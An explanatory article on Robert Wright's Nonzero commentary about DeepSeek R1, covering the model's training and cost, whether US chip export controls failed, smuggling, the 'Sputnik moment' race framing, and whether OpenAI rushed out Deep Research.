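# Robert Wright's Nonzero on DeepSeek R1 and the US–China AI race

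## What was DeepSeek R1, and what did Nonzero publish about it?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model released on 20 January 2025 by DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI then offered to the public, at a small fraction of the price, and anyone could download it. A week later, alarmed investors sold shares in American technology companies, which lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. The release also intensified a dispute over US chip controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The American journalist Robert Wright, who publishes the newsletter and podcast Nonzero, argued that R1 exposed a flaw in the controls and that the US should negotiate with China over AI instead of trying to outrun it.

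### The model

A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, an early version of o1, in September 2024 and kept its trained parameters private. DeepSeek published the trained parameters of R1, which makes R1 an open-weight model. By September 2025, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

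Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how the company made it. They started from V3, a general language model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, and trained its base version by reinforcement learning, an automated form of trial and error. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A program gave every answer a score *r*, mainly for being correct, and the training procedure then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

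$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The procedure made the model more likely to produce answers like those that beat their group's average, which have a positive *A*, and less likely to produce answers like those below it. It needs no worked solutions from people. It also needs no second large model to judge the answers, which saves compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only in this way, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, the team began with a few thousand readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning.

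R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, slightly above the December 2024 version of o1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 97.3%, level with o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 71.5%, slightly below o1. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and they favour the kind of task it had trained R1 on, in which a program can check the answer. DeepSeek said R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 in software engineering.

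Even so, Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called R1 the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of anything from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. OpenAI had by then announced but not released a stronger successor, o3. R1 had therefore caught up with the best public model but not with the frontier, the most capable models in existence.

### What it cost

The journalist Garrison Lovely estimated that R1 cost users about 27 times less than o1. The most widely repeated figure, $5.6 million, is for training V3, though it was taken to be the cost of making R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the 2.788 million hours of chip time used in V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the rent is assumed, the total also doesn't show what the company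 paid for its chips.

DeepSeek did not publish a training cost for R1 itself until September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. Guo and colleagues put it at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip hours at the same assumed rent. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and preparing training data for $10,000. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion, including its stock of chips and its earlier research. Both numbers can be right, because the smaller is roughly the cost of repeating a successful run when you already know exactly what to do, while the larger is the cost of building a company that can carry one out.

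Investors reacted to the smaller figure. If a good model needed so little compute, the companies that sell compute might be worth less than investors had thought. On Monday 27 January, a month after the V3 figure became public, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) recounts that the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for any company listed in the US. Lovely put the losses across the market at nearly $1 trillion.

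### The chip controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and R1 on 512 of the same type. It had obtained the chips legally.

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce barred unlicensed sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules were meant to impede China's progress in AI, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). They covered Nvidia's two leading chips, the A100 and the H100, but applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to below the second limit and sold the result as the H800. Investing.com's *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025) describes the H800 as designed specifically for the Chinese market.

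Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023, when the Department of Commerce closed this gap. It dropped the limit on connections and judged chips mainly by their computing power, which brought the H800 under the ban. Nvidia has confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

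Slow connections are a handicap because the chips that train a large model share the work and must keep exchanging results. DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into this problem, writing software that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, so the cluster spends little time waiting. Whether R1 discredited the export controls depends partly on how much importance one gives to that software and to the lawful chip sales before October 2023.

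### Wright before R1

Wright wrote *Nonzero*, *The Evolution of God* and *Why Buddhism Is True*. The newsletter takes its name and main idea from *Nonzero*. In a non-zero-sum game, the parties can all gain or all lose, and Wright thinks that relations between countries are increasingly like this. He also writes often about "cognitive empathy", his term for understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sharing their feelings or aims.

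Nonzero's weekly news digest, *The Earthling*, is written by Wright, his managing editor Connor Echols, or both. The podcast is mostly conversations with guests. Much of this material has a free part followed by a part for paying subscribers.

Wright had formed his view of AI and China well before R1. In June 2023, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023) argued that AI required a change in American foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, but this time "toward engagement, not confrontation". Wright wrote that the US should reverse its slide into a second cold war and draw China into an international effort to guide the technology. He considered the social disruption he expected within a few years reason enough to do this, even for people who don't believe AIs will seize power. A version of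 the essay also ran in the *Washington Post*.

By October 2024 he had turned to the chip controls, which he usually calls the "chip war". That month he recorded NonZero Newsletter's *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?* (2024) with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group. The programme notes give only segment titles, but these lean heavily against the controls: "How Biden boosted China's chip industry", "Clear costs and unclear benefits of the chip war", and, for subscribers, "How the US is making war over Taiwan more likely".

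Wright held his position before R1, which gave him a vivid example for it. He would very likely have kept that position even if DeepSeek's model had failed.

### The Earthling of 24 January

Given that history, it is surprising that Nonzero's first item on R1 discussed the model without mentioning the chip controls. In *The AI Wave Accelerates*, Wright (2025) took R1 as evidence about the speed of AI progress.

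Wright began with Paul Schrader, the screenwriter of *Taxi Driver*, who had given ChatGPT an old script and thought its notes were as good as any he had ever had from a film executive. Schrader had then asked it for ideas for Paul Schrader scripts and thought them better than his own. Wright offered R1 as a further sign that the AI revolution might come faster than many people assumed. He mentioned China only in a joke that AI watchers' reactions had ranged from "Wow!" to "Oh no!", depending on their feelings about the country.

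R1 interested Wright because it was a reasoning model. People had been predicting that AI progress would slow, because adding compute and data to training was bringing smaller and smaller gains. Wright had discussed this ten days earlier with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in an episode with a segment called "Is large language model progress reaching a plateau?" (NonZero Newsletter, 2025). He now wrote that reasoning models had pushed that worry aside. They need much more compute than ordinary models while people are using them, but not during training. He cited o3 and a Google model whose mathematics and science skills had improved sharply within a month. R1's particular contribution was its openness, which would let other researchers build on it and so speed up progress more than OpenAI's closed models could.

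Later evidence supports him on both points, at least for R1. Turning V3 into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as training V3 itself. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

In the rest of the passage, Wright discussed the dangers of AI and the executives who had stopped mentioning them. That week Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce a huge AI infrastructure project. Altman did not mention the workers AI would displace, or his own remark two years earlier that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Wright reported that researchers increasingly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work,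 to arrive sooner than they had thought, perhaps as early as 2026. Many of them worried that so few people were talking about it.

He ended with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within three years. In 2011 an interviewer had asked Legg how likely human extinction was within a year or so of AGI. Legg said he didn't know: "Maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent."

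Elsewhere in the same issue, Wright recommended cognitive empathy towards Russia, an American rival, though he did not yet apply the idea to DeepSeek. Western intelligence officials had concluded that accidents, not Russian sabotage, caused recent damage to cables in the Baltic Sea, and Wright argued from this that governments should be slower to assume the worst.

### From acceleration to the chip war

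Four days later, after the market fall, Wright turned to US chip controls. Introducing *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* (2025), he wrote that R1 "highlights a fundamental flaw in America's chip war on China". He did not name the flaw in the introduction, but referred readers to a subscriber-only conversation with Echols. A 13-minute podcast of the two men on the same subject, *Bonus Episode: The Meaning of the DeepSeek Shock* (2025), came out that day. The free half of the post was a short video on how the controls could lead to war in Taiwan.

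Three podcasts followed within about a week. Wright recorded *The AI Tsunami Approaches* (2025) with the psychologist Paul Bloom on 29 January, including a ten-minute segment on the model titled "DeepSeek-R1: Salvo or olive branch?" In *The China AI Panic* (2025), Wright and Echols discussed "Trump, China and AI". Triolo then returned for *The Truth About DeepSeek* (2025), an hour-long episode that covered "sketchy" stories about the company and its links with the Chinese government. October's question came up again near the end, in a more doubtful form: "Did the chip war on China really backfire?"

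Nonzero returned to R1 in March, when another Chinese product caused a stir: Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks online by itself. In *The real message from China's latest AI sensation*, Wright and Echols (2025) used Manus to argue for international rules on AI and also looked back at R1. They discussed Manus again in a podcast, *Another DeepSeek Moment?* (2025). The free text of the March digest contains a much fuller argument than the introduction of 28 January, but Wright and Echols are both credited, so the wording is not Wright's alone.

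In order, with recording dates for the conversations of 29 January and after, the main items were these:

| Date (2025) | Item | Author or speakers | Form | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | *The AI Wave Accelerates* | Wright | Earthling | Passage on R1 open |
| 28 January | *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* | Wright | Newsletter post with video | Introduction open, conversation on R1 paywalled |
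| 28 January | *Bonus Episode* | Wright and Echols | Podcast | Paywalled |
| 29 January | *The AI Tsunami Approaches* | Wright and Bloom | Podcast | Segment on R1 free |
| 31 January | *The China AI Panic* | Echols and Wright | Podcast | Segment on China and AI free |
| 5 February | *The Truth About DeepSeek* | Wright and Triolo | Podcast | First hour free, remainder paywalled |
| 14 March | *The real message from China's latest AI sensation* | Wright and Echols | Earthling | Passage on Manus and R1 open |
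| 14 March | *Another DeepSeek Moment?* | Echols and Wright | Podcast | First 47 minutes free, remainder paywalled |

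## Did R1 show that the chip controls had failed?

Wright wrote little publicly about what R1 proved. His post of 28 January 2025 mentioned a "fundamental flaw" in the chip war but didn't say what it was. He and Echols were more specific on 14 March, in a response to Anthropic, an American AI company that had just urged the US government to tighten the controls. They thought tightening the controls might be "a fool's errand", because the "fairly draconian" restrictions already in force "had failed to keep China away from the frontier of AI advance".

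Critics often conflated the claim that the controls did not hold China back with the claim that they backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip. Either could be true without the other. For example, a country can learn to use chips more efficiently and still fall behind because it has too few.

In March, Wright and Echols claimed only that the controls had not held China back. The title of the January post, *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*, suggests that the controls backfired. But the free half of that post was about Taiwan, so "self-defeating" may refer to the danger of war there. On 5 February, after a longer segment called "The real lesson to take from DeepSeek", Wright and Triolo spent four minutes on whether the controls had backfired. NonZero Newsletter's published notes don't give either man's answer.

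### The H800 loophole

Most defenders of the controls began by pointing to the H800s that DeepSeek had bought legally before the October 2023 ban. They argued that R1 had exposed a hole in the first set of rules, and that the government had since closed it.

Gregory Allen's report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, explains how the loophole arose. In October 2022, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed within the new limits, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, until then. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds spare circuits and electrical fuses into its chips so that it can isolate defects after manufacture. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow its connections and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed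 only minor redesign. Officials understood by December 2022 that the policy was not working, according to Allen's sources, but they did not change it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, though some of those chips had little to do with AI.

DeepSeek also had older chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. So DeepSeek acquired the chips behind R1 under looser restrictions than those in force when Wright and Echols were writing. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), argued that faster action would have left DeepSeek to train on the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance.

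Chip controls also work slowly, because companies keep using the chips they already own. Huw Roberts made this point in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, and thought the 2023 rules might not yet have had their full effect. Allen expected the largest effects to come later, as American companies installed Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips while China's chipmakers remained limited to older manufacturing technology.

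Statements by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complicate Wright's argument. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In another interview he said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. When users rushed to DeepSeek after R1's release, the service suffered outages and stopped accepting new registrations. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it probably lacked the chips to serve everyone. The controls clearly hurt DeepSeek, but not enough to stop it from building a model close to the best.

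Ball thought the controls aim to limit China's capacity to run AI for millions or billions of people, which is where he expected the economic and military benefits to arise. He considered a single company's benchmark results the wrong test of the controls. A company was always likely to reach a particular benchmark, he argued, partly because it can train on a stronger model's answers.

### Falling costs

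In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3's low cost should not have surprised anyone. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and lobbied for the export controls, but his argument is specific enough to check.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models, by about as much as if their training budgets had been halved. A model like V3, released a year after them, should therefore cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times less to train. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it trained 9 to 12 months before Amodei was writing. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was only about five times less. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on the existing trend at best.

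The fourfold rate is plausible. Lin and Heim reported that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and that better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. Together, these cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. The discount for V3's quality is harder to check because it depends on Amodei's judgement.

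Amodei also pointed to reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He argued that talented engineers with that many chips could be expected to build a strong model, so R1 did not show that the controls had failed. This is an odd defence of the policy, because if Amodei was right, a Chinese company had come within a factor of three of its American rivals' chip supply more than two years after the controls began. Amodei's answer was that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought the test would come in 2026 or 2027, when he expected the most advanced AI to require millions.

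A made-up example shows why both sides could claim support from falling costs. Suppose country A has 100,000 chips, country B has 10,000, and a certain level of ability requires the output of 50,000 chips. Then both countries learn to get ten times as much from each chip.

| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power before, in chips | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Reaches the 50,000-chip level? | Yes | No | |
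| Computing power after, in chips of the old efficiency | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Reaches the 50,000-chip level? | Yes | Yes | |

The unchanged ratio supports the defenders of the controls, because Country A can use the same discovery to build something far beyond B's reach. CSIS and RAND both expected American companies to do this with DeepSeek's published methods. The last row supports Wright, because Country B now has an ability that the chip restrictions had denied it, and it keeps that ability even though A's total is larger. B's new ability matters more than the ratio if the worry is what a dangerous model could do in anyone's hands.

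The example also gives a rough idea of how much time the controls can buy. At a fourfold improvement each year, a tenfold gain takes about 20 months:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} \approx 1.66 \text{ years}$$

So A's tenfold advantage in chips would keep it about 20 months ahead if the ratio held and B could not copy A's work. Copying would shorten the delay. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek might have trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. Allen thought the evidence for this was quite strong. He also thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls.

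### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

A Brookings commentary of 29 January 2025 made the fullest case that the controls backfired, arguing that "scarcity fosters innovation." It argued that Chinese engineers had to find new methods because they could not simply add more chips, while American engineers with plentiful compute feel less pressure to use it well.

DeepSeek's work to overcome the H800's slow connections somewhat supports this. Its engineers wrote some instructions in a lower-level language than CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming software, which few AI developers do, to get finer control over the chips.

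But Allen gave three reasons to doubt that the controls helped China overall. Every leading AI company already had a strong financial motive to save compute, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls, because fast trading depends on it. With more chips, China might also have been further along, perhaps even ahead of the US. And Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so those it did not sell to China went to other customers, most of them American. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity helped that much, start-ups with little compute would lead the field.

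That last argument is weaker than it seems, because scarcity could improve a company's engineering without making up for the missing chips. The evidence suggests that the controls led DeepSeek to particular efficiencies, but it gives little reason to think that they made Chinese AI stronger than it would otherwise have been. The open part of the March digest does not depend on that second claim.

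### Smuggling

Some defenders of the controls suspected that DeepSeek had more powerful chips than it admitted. Nvidia has never been able to sell the H100 legally in China, so if DeepSeek had any, someone had probably smuggled them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, claimed in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

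DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s it had, so its own account cannot settle whether it trained on H800s. But as the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, its software is good evidence that it did, since engineers with faster connections between chips would have had less reason to work so hard around slow ones. Allen concluded that a model like V3 could be trained on H800s alone, though DeepSeek might also own other chips.

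The evidence for smuggling in general is much stronger. Reporters at The Information interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, which makes sense because Chinese companies could still legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones.

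Amodei did not think smuggling could defeat the controls. He argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Later estimates make this look too confident. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each chip and its supporting equipment use two kilowatts, that is about 750,000 chips, worth $15 billion at the $20,000 each implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek.

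In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The next month, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported insiders' claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed smuggling investigations. Both are allegations, but the second concerns the department that enforces the controls.

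### The case for Wright

The H800 was one of several failures, and each one makes the loophole defence weaker. Officials told Allen that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies, the silicon pieces at the heart of its processors, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A US plan to restrict the fast memory that AI chips need also leaked months before it took effect, so Huawei had time to stockpile at least a year's supply.

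In January 2025, Brookings had identified two other weaknesses, the black market and companies' ability to use chips in other countries over the internet. A government can fix such problems after discovering them, but if the fixes regularly take a year or more, China spends much of its time facing flawed rules. Wright and Echols judged the controls as the US ran them, which is a fair standard for a policy with serious downsides.

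DeepSeek was also less of an isolated case than Ball's reply suggests. At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match or beat o1 on important tests, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Even Allen, who wanted stricter enforcement, wrote that controls could at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to get chips.

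The Brookings commentary only partly supports Wright's position. It recommended that the US stay ahead through domestic investment and light regulation, which would replace the chip war with a faster race rather than the negotiated restraint Wright wanted.

### The evidence by late 2026

Almost two years later, China's best models were still some months behind America's. Amodei had judged V3 to be level with American models 7 to 10 months older, so the controls have not produced the rapidly widening lead that some supporters hoped for. Wright and Echols have so far been right on the narrow point that the controls would not keep China away from the frontier.

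The difference in computing power is far larger. *Huawei Horinger*, a page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. According to Allen, the world's largest AI cluster, Colossus in Tennessee, already had 200,000 H100s by early 2025.

China's own chip production is even further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of roughly 200 to 1 in total computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to 1 but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, which would still leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead. These figures compare only two companies, and China also gets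 computing power from imports, rentals, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers.

Huawei's chips have nevertheless become useful to DeepSeek. In early 2025, Allen's sources said that DeepSeek considered them years away from being a viable alternative to Nvidia's. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The chips were running a finished model, which is easier to move to new hardware than training is. The inference code DeepSeek released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", but expected it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

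Training remains harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, though they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. In *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, Yang blames delays to DeepSeek's planned R2 model on the American controls and on Beijing's pressure to use Huawei chips. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that was technically plausible.

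The US has tightened the rules again, this time to address the remote access that Brookings had warned about 22 months earlier. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

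Supplies were already tightening before the rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Such prices suggest that Chinese buyers cannot easily replace the chips that the controls block.

Yet the same government has been approving sales of the H200, an improved version of the H100. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the office that administers the controls pressed his staff to speed up those approvals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

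## How did R1 become an argument for racing faster?

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the day before the market fall, Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and had long opposed AI safety regulation. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported the post on Monday morning, before the American markets opened. By Monday night, President Trump and Sam Altman had both responded to R1 by promising to compete harder.

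### The Sputnik comparison

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, quotes a confidential White House report's concern that American prestige had "sustained a severe blow". Congress responded in 1958 by creating NASA and passing the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. The Apollo programme landed Americans on the Moon in 1969. Sputnik also encouraged a belief that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the US. This supposed "missile gap" helped justify an American build-up, though the US was ahead.

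People who call something a Sputnik moment usually mean that a rival has taken the lead and that the country should make a national effort to overtake it. Andreessen's post didn't say what that effort should be. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he had earlier written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. His firm had also funded a 2024 campaign against a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The campaign warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". For Andreessen, competing with China seems to have meant lighter regulation more than a new government agency like NASA.

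The comparison fits the technology badly. The Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, while DeepSeek published R1's methods and its trained parameters. Andrew Sharp, who writes for the technology newsletter Stratechery, said it was as if the Russians had reached space "and then explained in great detail how they got there". American companies could use whatever they found helpful.

The US also had no satellite in orbit when Sputnik launched in October 1957, whereas OpenAI and Google both had reasoning models before R1 came out. Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He thought several companies could do this for a while because training models to reason was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected the opportunity to close as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

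The comparison is more defensible as a description of the mood. Amodei himself considered it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, which had never happened before. Sharp thought the alarm was probably a healthy corrective to American complacency. Malik argued that if a US university had built R1, people would have celebrated it without the global uproar. He is probably right about the politics, but investors' worry that AI would need fewer chips did not depend on who had built the model.

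### Trump and Altman respond

On Monday 27 January, Trump told Republican lawmakers in Florida that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). But he also called cheaper AI "a positive", since American companies could copy the method and spend less. In the same speech he promised to "unleash our tech companies", as Townhall reported, and reminded the lawmakers that he had revoked President Biden's AI regulations the week before (Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*).

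David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. If a company subject to those rules had caught up with o1, its success was poor evidence that safety rules make a country lose the race.

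Altman posted late that night that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He promised better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

### Nonzero and Amodei's "unipolar world"

Nonzero called all this a "panic". Wright and Echols "discuss the panic over R1" in the 28 January bonus episode, according to its description, and they titled their 31 January podcast "The China AI Panic". NonZero Newsletter's programme notes list 26 minutes on the subject but do not include what either man said. Neither those notes nor Wright's open post of 28 January mentions Sputnik.

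In *Washington Gets the Full Musk Treatment*, from the same day's *Earthling*, Echols (2025) criticised the essay in which Amodei defended the chip controls. Amodei had written that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a time, with only the US and its allies having the most powerful models. He thought they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. Echols summarised this as a call to keep America ahead "so the West can dominate the world".

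Echols then described a 2017 video that AI safety advocates had dug up after the essay appeared. In it, Amodei warned that a race between the US and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He said that countries racing hard against an adversary create the conditions for something neither side wants. This is the kind of non-zero-sum argument Wright has made for years, though Echols did not use the term.

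Echols left out Amodei's reasons for wanting the lead. Amodei feared that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could devote more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, come to dominate the world. He also argued that the Chinese government had violated human rights and would be much less restrained if it matched the US in AI. In a footnote, he said the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should still get AI's medical and scientific benefits.

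Amodei's two positions can be reconciled. Someone might think that a race is dangerous but that losing it to an authoritarian government is worse, or hope that a large lead would give the US time to be careful. But the 2025 essay doesn't discuss accidents, so Echols had good reason to bring up the older warning.

### Was Deep Research rushed out?

A week later, Nonzero had a possible example of what Amodei had warned about in 2017. On 2 February, six days after Altman's promise, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports (OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025)). NonZero Newsletter's staff wrote of Altman, "He wasn't bluffing!" in *What Trump gets wrong about US power*, the *Earthling* of 7 February, which has no individual byline. They asked whether OpenAI had released the product without proper testing, and printed part of a forthcoming interview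 in which Wright asked Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, the same question.

Deep Research ran on o3, which OpenAI had not released in any other form. Hendrycks said his "current guess" was that OpenAI had not tested it adequately and had probably rushed it out. OpenAI had given outsiders, including Hendrycks, a month to look for dangerous behaviour in a smaller model, o3-mini, but he knew of no similar programme for o3. "But that's speculation," he added. Wright then asked whether the less dangerous model had been tested and the more dangerous one had not. Hendrycks answered, "That seems right, yeah," which went beyond his guess that the testing was inadequate and came close to saying there was none.

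OpenAI had already said otherwise in a note dated 3 February, which is reproduced in *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT* (2025). The company said it had rigorously tested the early version of o3 behind deep research and rated it "medium" risk. The *Earthling* did not mention the note.

OpenAI gave much more detail on 25 February in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a report on the model's risks. The company repeated that it had tested the model before the first launch. It rated the risk as medium for cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous action. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it in cybersecurity. Without web access, Deep Research solved 47% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Several biology tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp"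 of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a capability that would have raised the rating to high.

So Hendrycks was wrong if he meant that nobody had tested the larger model. Whether the testing was adequate is harder to say, especially from OpenAI's own account. The company also used outside testers, but its description of their work gives no dates, so some of it may have come after 2 February. It also said it did further testing before expanding access. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, noted that the report came out on the day OpenAI began offering the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers. People paying $200 a month had already been using it for more than three weeks.

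DeepSeek was probably not the main reason OpenAI launched Deep Research. OpenAI had trained the model on browsing tasks created for it and had written new privacy and safety tests, which would be very hard to do in six days. Google had released a product with the same name and almost the same purpose in December. In the week before Altman's post, OpenAI had also launched Operator, an agent that can control a computer, and it introduced Deep Research as its "next agent".

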